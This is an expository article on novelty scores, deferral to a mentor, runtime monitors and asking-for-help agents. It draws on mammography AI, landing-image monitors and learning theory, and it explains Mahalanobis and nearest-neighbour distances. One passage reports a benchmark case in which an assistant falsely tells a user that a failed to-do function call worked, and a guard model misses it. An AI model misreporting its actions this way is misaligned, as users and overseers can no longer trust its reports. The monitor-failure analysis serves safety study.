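# Does distance in a model's own representations predict where its competence transfers?

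## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples and then have to handle new inputs. They handle some of these as well as the old ones but fail on others, often with no outward sign. One common safeguard measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from past inputs, and hands the decision to a person or a stronger system if the input is too far away. This handover is usually called deferral, and the person or system that takes over is called the mentor. The safeguard is based on the idea that competence fades with distance. Behaviour that was correct or safe on known inputs should transfer to nearby ones, meaning that it stays correct or safe there, but become doubtful on more distant ones.

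Breast-cancer screening in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen offers a practical example of the problem. In 2022 and 2023, the screening sites there used X-ray machines made by Siemens, GE and Philips. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, later ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 of the scans. The software scores each scan from 0 to 100, and the team counted a score of 23 or more as a warning. At that threshold, it caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens machines, the same share on the GE machines, and 65.7% on the Philips machines. According to an executive of the software's manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software performed worse on Philips scans because it was trained on too few of them, but they also list image processing and patient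 positioning as possible causes.

Now suppose the same software can defer, and a Philips scan arrives. Answering risks a missed cancer, but deferring on every Philips scan would send a quarter of the programme's images back to the radiologists, and the software would have got most of those right. To decide which scans to defer, it needs a measure of familiarity that it can compute from the scan alone.

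### Representation, distance and novelty score

Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure how similar two photographs are, because shifting a photograph slightly sideways changes nearly every pixel but not what the picture shows. A neural network's representations are a better basis for comparison. The network processes an input in a series of steps, called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer, which many papers call "features" or an "embedding". For example, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a small image classifier that turns each photograph into 512 numbers, from which the final layer picks one of ten labels.

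Those 512 numbers can be used as coordinates, which makes each photograph a point in a 512-dimensional space. A novelty score is any number that rises as a new point gets further from a set of reference points. Gogulapati's version is based on the classifier's guess. If the guess is "truck", the score is the distance from the new point to the average position of trucks that the classifier had labelled correctly. Other versions use the distance to the closest stored examples (nearest-neighbour distance) or allow for how widely the data spread in each direction (Mahalanobis distance).

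Which images a network represents as close together depends on what it learned in training, which may not be what a doctor cares about. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked up each image's 50 nearest neighbours in ten models that compute representations of tumour tissue. In nine of the models, more neighbours came from the same medical centre than showed the same cancer type. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in current models. A familiar cancer from an unfamiliar laboratory can therefore be far from the reference points.

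### Three questions that sound like one

"Is this input unfamiliar?" can stand for three different questions.

Does the input come from a new source? Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, or OOD. For someone who knew both sources exactly, the best possible novelty score would be the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

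which is how likely the new source is to produce the input *x*, divided by how likely the old one is. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out, this ratio has no term for the cost of a wrong prediction. It has none for the model either. Replace the classifier with a better one and the ideal novelty score stays exactly as it was.

Will the model's answer be wrong? Here everything depends on the model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

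$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) the true one. They argue that novelty detection only ever served as a stand-in for finding the inputs outside this set. Paplhám and colleagues divide error further. Some of it no model could avoid, because the input is ambiguous; the excess over that floor, which they call regret, is the part that a better model could remove. They ranked fourteen methods by how well each picked out regret and again by how well each detected novelty. On photographs with about fifty human labels apiece, the correlation between the two rankings ran from 0.04 to 0.53, depending on the measure of error and the new source.

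A language model can behave unsafely without making a mistake in the ordinary sense, for example by giving accurate instructions for something dangerous. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant tries to add an item to a to-do list, the function call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A guard model, meaning a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, missed this because every function call in its training data had succeeded and carried the label "safe". A novelty detector flagged the conversation because the error message looked like nothing in the training data. Such a detector might also flag a harmless chat in Swahili because it is unfamiliar, so the benchmark includes 500 harmless Swahili chats to test for this.

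### Near and far, right and wrong

A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. The St. Gallen figures include all four combinations of near or far and right or wrong, if "near" means the makes that dominated the training data and "far" means Philips. Blum and colleagues measured no distances, so these labels rest on the executive's description. The counts cover cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

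| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near (Siemens, GE) | It flags a cancer on a Siemens scan: 78 of 82 cases | It misses a cancer on a GE scan: 4 of 82 cases |
| Far (Philips) | It flags a cancer on a Philips scan: 21 of 33 cases | It misses a cancer on a Philips scan: 12 of 33 cases |

Guérin and colleagues call the near-but-wrong cases in-distribution errors and the far-but-right ones model generalisation. Their example of model generalisation is a brightened photograph of a cat. The classifier still labelled it "cat", although the same brightening cut its accuracy on the test images from 94% to 38%. A system that defers to its mentor based on distance wastes the mentor's time on such cases. Near-but-wrong cases are worse where mistakes are dangerous, because the system gives no warning of them.

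The table leaves out the women without cancer, who were the great majority. Among them, the software did better on the far machine, Philips. It raised a false alarm for 4.6% of those scanned on Philips machines and about 23% of the others, because Philips scans generally got lower scores. Counting both false alarms and missed cancers, the software was wrong on roughly 5% of Philips scans and 23% of the rest. A novelty score that flagged every Philips scan would therefore flag the group with the fewest errors but the most missed cancers. It would be worse than chance at detecting errors overall, but quite good at detecting the dangerous ones.

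### How to judge a score

The system defers when a score is above a threshold and answers when it is below. Recall is the share of positives, the cases one wants to catch, that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little on its own. Feng and colleagues fix the false positive rate by setting each threshold so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed it, and then report how many unsafe ones do.

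AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It needs no threshold, and 1 is perfect while 0.5 is guessing. Researchers choose what counts as "positive", so the same score can have different AUROCs for novelty (new inputs against old), errors (wrong answers against right ones) and unsafe behaviour. A high value on one does not guarantee a high value on the others. These uses are easy to confuse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counted four separate fields working on failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines.

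A good AUROC also suggests that a good threshold exists without ensuring that it is easy to find (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from London, using Google's mammography software. The team chose the software's threshold on images from 2016 and ran it silently beside human readers in 2023. It ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98. But it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, well above target, so the team had to reset the threshold.

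For a system that defers, the most informative plot is the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The curve starts at full coverage and shows how risk changes as the system defers on more inputs, highest-scoring first. If the score is useless, risk stays roughly flat however many inputs go to the mentor. Gogulapati's classifier was wrong on 7.1% of test photographs, but deferring on the 15% with the most spread-out output probabilities reduced the error rate on the rest to about 2%. The distance score from the same network ranked errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.92.

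### A perfect novelty score that cannot find errors

Suppose a classifier reads eight scans, four from the old machine and four from a new one, and gets one wrong on each machine.

| Scan | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | old | old | old | old | new | new | new | new |
| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |

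Every new scan scores higher than every old one, so the AUROC for novelty is 1. For errors, pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the six right ones gives twelve pairs. Scan C scores higher than A and B, and scan F scores higher than A, B, D and E. The wrong answer has the higher score in six of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC for errors is 0.5. With the threshold between 4 and 5, the system defers on every scan from the new machine. The mentor receives half the scans, and the error rate among the rest is still one in four.

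The classifier errs equally often on both machines, so knowing the machine doesn't help predict whether its answer is correct. A novelty score helps identify errors only to the extent that they become more common with distance, which can't be determined from the score alone.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, studied when to trust a network that identifies which part of the fetus an ultrasound image shows. Scores from a second network, trained to recognise the scanner, were the best for detecting images from new sites and cheaper equipment, but worse than the first network's own scores for deciding when that network should abstain. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, found the opposite pattern on materials data. Fifteen novelty detectors performed at chance level, yet deferring on their scores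 still removed large errors somewhat more often than deferring at random.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Aviation engineers have built these distinctions into separate components. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add three monitors to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitors are programs that run alongside the network and reject doubtful cases.

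One monitor checks the operational design domain, the conditions for which the engineers built the system. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach cone, without using the image. A data-distribution monitor measures four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme relative to the training data. After the network has run, a model-scope monitor compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training and rejects whatever falls outside their range.

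Under this scheme, distance in a model's representations counts as a model-scope monitor, although most of the literature classifies it as OOD detection. Dario and colleagues classify it this way because a representation depends on both the image and how the network processes it, so an alarm could result from an unusual image or from unusual processing of an ordinary one.

The choice mattered in their results. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated landing images. The data-distribution monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the network was wrong on about 21% of those, so rejecting images at random would have done nearly as well. The model-scope monitor rejected 10.6%, and the network was wrong on about 38% of those.

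Deliberately corrupting the images reversed the order. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of the images. The data-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the model-scope monitor caught about one error in seventeen. When a change is severe enough that the network nearly always fails, detecting novel images is almost the same as detecting errors. Under the heaviest fog, the network failed on only 29.3% of the images, but the data-distribution monitor rejected 95% of all the images, and the network was right about seven in ten of those it rejected.

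## How an agent can use distance to decide when to ask for help

The monitors on the landing aircraft check a network that has finished learning. An agent that learns while it acts has a harder problem, because it usually learns whether an action is good by trying it, and some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it has no information about which is which, it can only guess. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. No algorithm can solve it without some extra assumption, and most of learning theory avoids it by assuming that every error is recoverable.

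Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also assume that the agent can ask a mentor and that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Under these assumptions, distance determines when the agent has to ask.

### The model

The agent acts for *T* rounds. In each round it sees an input *x* and either picks an action itself or asks the mentor, who reveals the action they would take, written π(*x*). Every action *a* has a payoff μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *a*) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through round *t* without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable error, such as a car crash or a serious medical mistake. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life one can observe whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the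 mentor's answers.

Multiplying the payoffs of all the rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Standard theory requires only that the *average* regret per round go to zero, which is too weak here. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk in every round has a tiny average regret, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 37%, and through 10,000 about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and his co-authors therefore want the total regret to go to zero as *T* grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient. Both are possible together only because the agent's settings depend on *T*, so an agent facing a longer run is stricter from the start.

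The yardstick is always the mentor. If the mentor is careless, an agent with zero regret is careless too.

### Local generalization

The assumption that links advice to distance is called local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here *x* is the present input and *x'* is another, perhaps from an earlier round. The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent does what the mentor would do in *x*. The second is the chance if the agent, still in *x*, does what the mentor would do in *x'*. On the right, ‖*x* − *x'*‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, as points in *n*-dimensional space, and *L* is a constant that limits how much the chance can fall per unit of distance. If *L* is 0.2 and the earlier input is 0.1 away, using the mentor's action for that input adds at most two percentage points to the risk.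 At a distance of 5 the limit is 100 points, so the assumption no longer rules anything out.

Both terms on the left concern the present input, but one uses the action the mentor would take at another input. If the mentor would do the same thing at both inputs, the left side is zero, however far apart they are. The assumption therefore matters only where the mentor's choice changes, and there it requires the two choices to be about equally safe. A driver heading for a cliff satisfies it by braking with some margin, because driving on a moment longer would do little harm, but violates it by braking at the last possible instant.

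Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even when the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

### The algorithm

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, the default learner, and puts a distance check in front of it. Each round goes as follows.

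1. The default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and draws its proposal according to those weights.
2. The agent looks through its stored cases for those in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the one nearest to the present input.
3. If that case lies within a threshold ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the input together with the answer.

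The agent also asks for help at random, regardless of distance, and then lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. The default learner improves through these random checks.

Suppose the inputs are the sizes of spots on X-rays. The agent has stored "leave it" for a 4 mm spot and "biopsy" for a 9 mm spot, and its threshold is 0.5 mm. A 4.2 mm spot arrives. If the default learner proposes leaving it, the nearest stored case with that advice is 0.2 mm away, so the agent goes ahead. If the learner proposes a biopsy, the nearest stored case with that advice is 4.8 mm away, so the agent asks for help, even though it has stored an almost identical spot. The agent therefore asks both when an input is unlike anything it has stored and when the proposed action conflicts with the advice stored for similar inputs. A novelty score that ignored the action would detect only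 unfamiliar inputs. Gogulapati's score similarly depends on the classifier's guess.

The safety proof has two parts. The default learner limits the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which its proposal differs from the mentor's choice. The distance check limits how much risk each mistake can add. The agent acts only if the mentor chose the same action in a situation within a distance of ε from the current one, so by local generalization the action is at most *L*ε riskier than the mentor's choice. The total added risk is at most *L*ε times the number of mistakes. A smaller ε reduces the risk each mistake can add, but the agent has to ask for help more often.

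### Why few questions can still mean near-certain catastrophe

A mentor and local generalization are not enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1, so there are problems in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does.

The construction has two actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, and which one doesn't depend on the neighbouring sections. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and slightly risky in the middle. The risk rises only as fast as *L* allows, so local generalization holds throughout. But an answer in one section gives the agent no information about which action is safe in the next.

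Suppose there are 1,000,000 rounds, *L* = 1 and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks once in each of 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess adds 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, and never more than 1 in 20,000, but after 450,000 of them the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, one per round, wrong guesses would add so little risk that the agent would avoid catastrophe with a probability of at least 61%. In the proof, the number of sections therefore grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than *T*.

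The trap works because the mentor's choices can switch back and forth arbitrarily often. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and that this set is limited in one of two ways.

One option is a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Rules of the form "biopsy every spot larger than *c*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule sends the smaller of two spots for biopsy and leaves the larger. This option also requires the inputs to be "smooth", which means that they can't concentrate in a tiny region of the space. The other option is a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best learner. The inputs may then come in any order, but this is a much stricter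 requirement on the policies. Even the size rules fail it, because an adversary can force mistakes without limit by picking spots closer and closer to the cutoff.

Under either condition, total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both go to zero. An agent that could learn the mentor's policy where mistakes are harmless can also learn it where they may be fatal, provided it can ask for help and local generalization holds.

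### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it cannot penalise an agent for steering itself into a bad position. The later paper compares their total rewards when each runs separately from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore loses reward in every later round.

Plaut and colleagues show that the same kind of algorithm still drives the average shortfall per round to zero. They split the shortfall into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in the states the agent does reach. Most of the proof goes into bounding the first part. This step requires local generalization to hold for consequences as well, meaning that an action borrowed from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same range of next states as the mentor's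 own choice would. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible errors, is never reset, and has infinitely many possible states. The last condition matters because a real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice.

### The cost of dimension

In the later paper, the bound on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

with the threshold set to ε = *T*<sup>−1/(*n*+1)</sup>. The table works this out for 1,000,000 rounds, leaving out constants and a term for how widely the inputs spread.

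| Dimensions (*n*) | Threshold (ε) | Questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 93% |

The 2024 paper had a looser bound, which gives 100,000 questions even in one dimension.

The growth comes from needing a stored case within ε of every input the agent might meet before it can act on its own everywhere. Halving ε doubles the number of cases needed along a line, but in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by 1,024. To keep the number manageable, the threshold has to be coarse. A coarse threshold makes each mistake more serious, so the default learner must make fewer mistakes, which requires more random checks. With the paper's settings, these checks are the largest item. In ten dimensions they account for the 534,000 in the table, while the questions triggered by distance come to about 285,000, again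 without constants.

The safety guarantee weakens at the same rate. The bound on the total added risk shrinks as *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>, which equals the share of rounds in the last column. In 100 dimensions that factor is 0.93 before multiplying by *L* and the other constants, and a bound on risk that is close to or above 1 gives no useful guarantee.

Neural networks often use representations with hundreds of dimensions or more. For the 512 numbers in Gogulapati's small image classifier, the formula gives about 987,000 questions in a million rounds. The share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to one in ten only after 10<sup>2*n*+2</sup> rounds, where *n* is the number of dimensions: 10,000 rounds in one dimension, 10<sup>22</sup> in ten, and 10<sup>1026</sup> in 512. The theorem therefore offers no practical reassurance when applied directly to such a representation.

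This is a worst-case bound, and a real agent might ask far less. The covering argument depends on how many balls of radius ε it takes to cover the inputs that actually occur. Photographs may occupy only a thin, curved sheet within the 512-dimensional space, and then *n* should be the sheet's own dimension, called the intrinsic dimension. It would have to be very low to help much, since two dimensions give 100,000 questions and three give 178,000. Plaut and colleagues suggest instead starting the agent with an existing data set, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. They also point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for problems in which every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. The difficulty with high dimensions is therefore a general problem of learning from distances and doesn't come from the need to avoid irrecoverable errors.

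### When there is no one to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor to ask. The agent has a policy that works well at one familiar point, and in each round it either follows this policy or abstains, which always earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and there is a limit to how fast the reward can change with distance.

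Caution is necessary in this setting because an agent that tries its policy in the first round without checking the distance can have an infinite expected loss if inputs can be extreme enough. But Liaw and Plaut use two imaginary worlds to show that checking the distance is not always enough. In both worlds, all inputs are equally far from the familiar point. In the first, the policy always earns 1, and in the second, it does worse the further away the input is. The agent cannot use distance to work out which world it is in. It could find out by trying the policy once, but it would risk an enormous loss. Abstaining is safe, but the agent learns nothing and, in the first world, misses a reward in every round. For less extreme streams of inputs, their algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region and stops wherever the evidence shows harm. Its guarantee worsens exponentially with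 the number of dimensions, and they consider it most meaningful when there are few.

### Deciding without a distance

An agent can also work out what it knows from the structure of the problem. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study learners that must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know". A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed bound.

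In their example, an agent learns the costs of the links in a network. Each link has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has seen that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. By subtraction, it can be certain that [0, 1, 1] costs 2, but it can't determine the cost of [0, 0, 1]. Distance would be a poor guide to which costs the agent can determine. A link with features [10, 0, 0] must cost 10, even though it would be 9 units from the nearest link the agent has seen, while the cost of [1, 0.1, 0] would be unknown at a distance of only 0.1.

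This certainty depends on knowing that costs are weighted sums, and it can require the learner to say "I don't know" very often. When learning which of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. The distance-based agent avoids this because it is allowed to make mistakes that do little harm.

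*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) applies similar caution to acting. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor never enters a trap, a state that permanently destroys value. So the agent takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the planning horizon, an exponent that doesn't depend on dimension, but it also rises steeply with the number of hypotheses. The agent can outperform its advisor as long as the advisor sometimes takes the best action, whereas Plaut's agents learn only to match their mentor.

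*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider infinitely many models of the world. The agent collects the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and plans for the worst of them. It tends to ask a mentor for help when the mentor could plausibly do much better than that worst case, and the chance of asking goes to zero over time. Designers can also choose a class of events and make the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause any of them, including events they never thought to forbid.

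The newest version of this idea, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), replaces distance with a different measure of novelty. A moment is novel if a short computer program reading the agent's history would halt at exactly that point. "Stop the first time the agent opens the valve" is a short program, so the first opening of the valve counts as novel. The agent's prior beliefs allow for huge losses, but all the rewards it has received are good, so it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. When its expected reward drops below a fixed level, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the prior allows for a large enough loss, the agent's own policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has done so. The share of rounds in which mentors act still goes to zero.

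These Bayesian agents avoid the curse of dimension but require more computation. Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that is beyond all its mentors. Finding a nearest neighbour is computationally easy by comparison, which is why Plaut and his co-authors chose distance.

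### Where the distance comes from

The distance-based agent needs what Plaut and colleagues call a nearest-neighbour distance oracle, which takes the new input and a set of stored inputs and returns the distance to the closest stored one. The agent doesn't need to be given *L* or the coordinates of its inputs. The distances must come from an encoding in which local generalization holds, but the agent doesn't need to be told which encoding that is.

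Their own example shows how strong this assumption is. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer if their density and location are also similar. But if the risk jumped for every spot over 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number might violate local generalization. Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar. The theorem would then still apply, but whoever builds that encoding must already know that something changes at 3 mm, which is the kind of thing the agent was supposed to learn from its mentor. A steep rise in risk would weaken the guarantee even without a sudden jump. If using the advice for a 3 mm spot added 30 percentage points of risk at 3.1 mm, *L* would have to be at least 3 per millimetre, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to *L*. If an encoding maps two inputs to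 the same point and the mentor's advice for one is dangerous for the other, no value of *L* is large enough.

The 2024 paper suggests that a score from an existing OOD detector could serve as the distance. The later paper lists its reliance on perfect distances as a limitation and compares them to a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. It proposes future work with imperfect detection or a looser form of local generalization. Perfect distances may be even harder to get than a perfect OOD detector, because the detector would only have to recognise every input from a new source, while the oracle must not put two inputs close together unless advice for one is nearly safe for the other.

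The dangerous error is underestimating the distance, because the agent then acts on advice that does not apply unless a random check happens to prevent it. The result is the same whether the representation is poor or someone deliberately altered the input.

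## Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

Plaut's agent gets its distances from an oracle. Real systems usually compute them from a trained network's representations, in one of two ways. Mahalanobis distance reduces the training data to a centre and a spread, and measures how far a new point lies from the centre relative to that spread. Nearest-neighbour distance keeps the training points and measures how far the new point is from the closest ones.

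### Distance in units of spread

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated in the training data. The data centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. In straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the point (3, 0) is further from the centre than (0, 2). But (3, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations out, which is fairly common, while (0, 2) is 4 standard deviations out, which is very rare if the data follow a bell curve. The Mahalanobis distances are therefore 1.5 and 4, the reverse of the Euclidean order.

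The general formula also allows for numbers that vary together:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here *z* is the representation of the new input, μ is the mean of the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. For (3, 0) this gives 9/4 = 2.25, and for (0, 2) it gives 4/0.25 = 16. Most papers leave out the square root, and doing so doesn't change the ranking.

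A single centre works badly when the data form clumps. Take two tight clusters of equal size around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Their overall mean is (0, 0), so a new point at exactly (0, 0) scores zero, as familiar as a point can be, although its nearest neighbour in the training data is about 3 away. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class its own mean and used the distance to the closest one:

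$$M(x) = \min_c \, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The point between the two clusters now gets a high score if each cluster is its own class, but it still gets a low score if both belong to the same class.

This method stores one mean per class and a single covariance matrix, which averages the spread of each class around its own mean. Sharing the matrix is nearly necessary because a representation of 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, and a class may have only a thousand training images. For a new input, the detector computes the distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest. It flags the input if this distance exceeds a threshold, typically set so that 95% of familiar images fall below it.

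Lee and colleagues justified the method by noting that if the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the ideal classifier would have the same form as the usual final layer of a neural network. That makes the assumption natural but doesn't show that it holds, because the same final layer can be used with features that have any distribution.

In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, had to detect photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the basic distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's highest output probability. The distance's detection rate rose to 96.4% with two additions: nudging each image slightly in the direction that reduced its distance before measuring it, and combining distances from several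 layers. As *Igeood* (2022) describes, fitting the layer weights requires familiar images and also examples of novel ones, which a deployed system may not have. Lee and colleagues reported that the method kept its performance when they tuned it on familiar data alone.

*Igeood* also notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, because the training data have zero variance in some directions and the distance calculation divides by variance. The usual remedy, a pseudo-inverse, ignores those directions. If a new input differs from the training data only in those directions, the difference adds nothing to its distance.

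### Subtracting a background distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction in the representation. For familiar inputs each term averages about 1, so a representation with hundreds of directions gives a total in the hundreds. This total varies randomly from image to image, and that variation can hide the increase from a new image that is unusual in only a few directions.

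Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. When they showed it photographs from CIFAR-10, the new images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance, and looked like the familiar ones in all the rest. Their remedy is to subtract a background distance:

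$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

MD<sub>k</sub> is the squared distance to the mean of class *k*, as before. MD<sub>0</sub> is the squared distance to the mean of all the training data, with a covariance fitted to the same data regardless of class. The score is the smallest value of MD<sub>k</sub> − MD<sub>0</sub> over the classes. Directions unrelated to class contribute almost equally to both distances, so their contributions mostly cancel.

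The two clusters illustrate both the benefit and the risk. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions. We can compare the point (0, 0), halfway between the clusters, with (3, 3), directly above one of them.

| Point | Distance to nearest class mean (squared) | Background distance (squared) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a cluster centre | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 900 | 0 | 900 |
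| (3, 3), above a cluster | 900 | 901 | −1 |

The relative score still flags the point between the clusters, where the class is in doubt. But it gives (3, 3) the same score as a cluster centre, even though (3, 3) is 30 standard deviations from anything in the training data. The score does not detect novelty in directions that the classes share, whether that novelty is noise or important.

On images from CIFAR-10, the relative version raised the AUROC for novelty from 0.75 to 0.81. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar classes, it raised the AUROC from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.69. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.66 early in training on the DNA task, but it got worse as the classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative version adds little when the features already suit the task well. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained image model on CIFAR-100, the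 AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.94 for the plain distance and from 0.80 to 0.93 for the relative one. They suspect that fine-tuning had removed most of the directions that don't help to separate classes.

### Distance to stored examples

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard test for bell-curve shape to a network's features, and the features of every class failed it. Their alternative stores the representation of each training image, scaled to length 1. It scales the representation of a new image in the same way, sorts the stored ones by distance, and uses the distance to the *k*-th closest:

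$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

After scaling, only the direction of a representation matters, and distances run from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones. Scaling was essential because familiar images tended to have longer representations than new ones, so two familiar images could be far apart merely because both were long. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, scaling cut the detector's miss rate on new images by 61 percentage points.

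With *k* = 1, a single odd training example can make a strange input look familiar. Plaut's agent is vulnerable to this because it needs only one stored case nearby. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet, where each category has about 1,000 images. The best *k* depends on how many examples are stored, and it fell to 10 when they kept only 1% of the ImageNet images.

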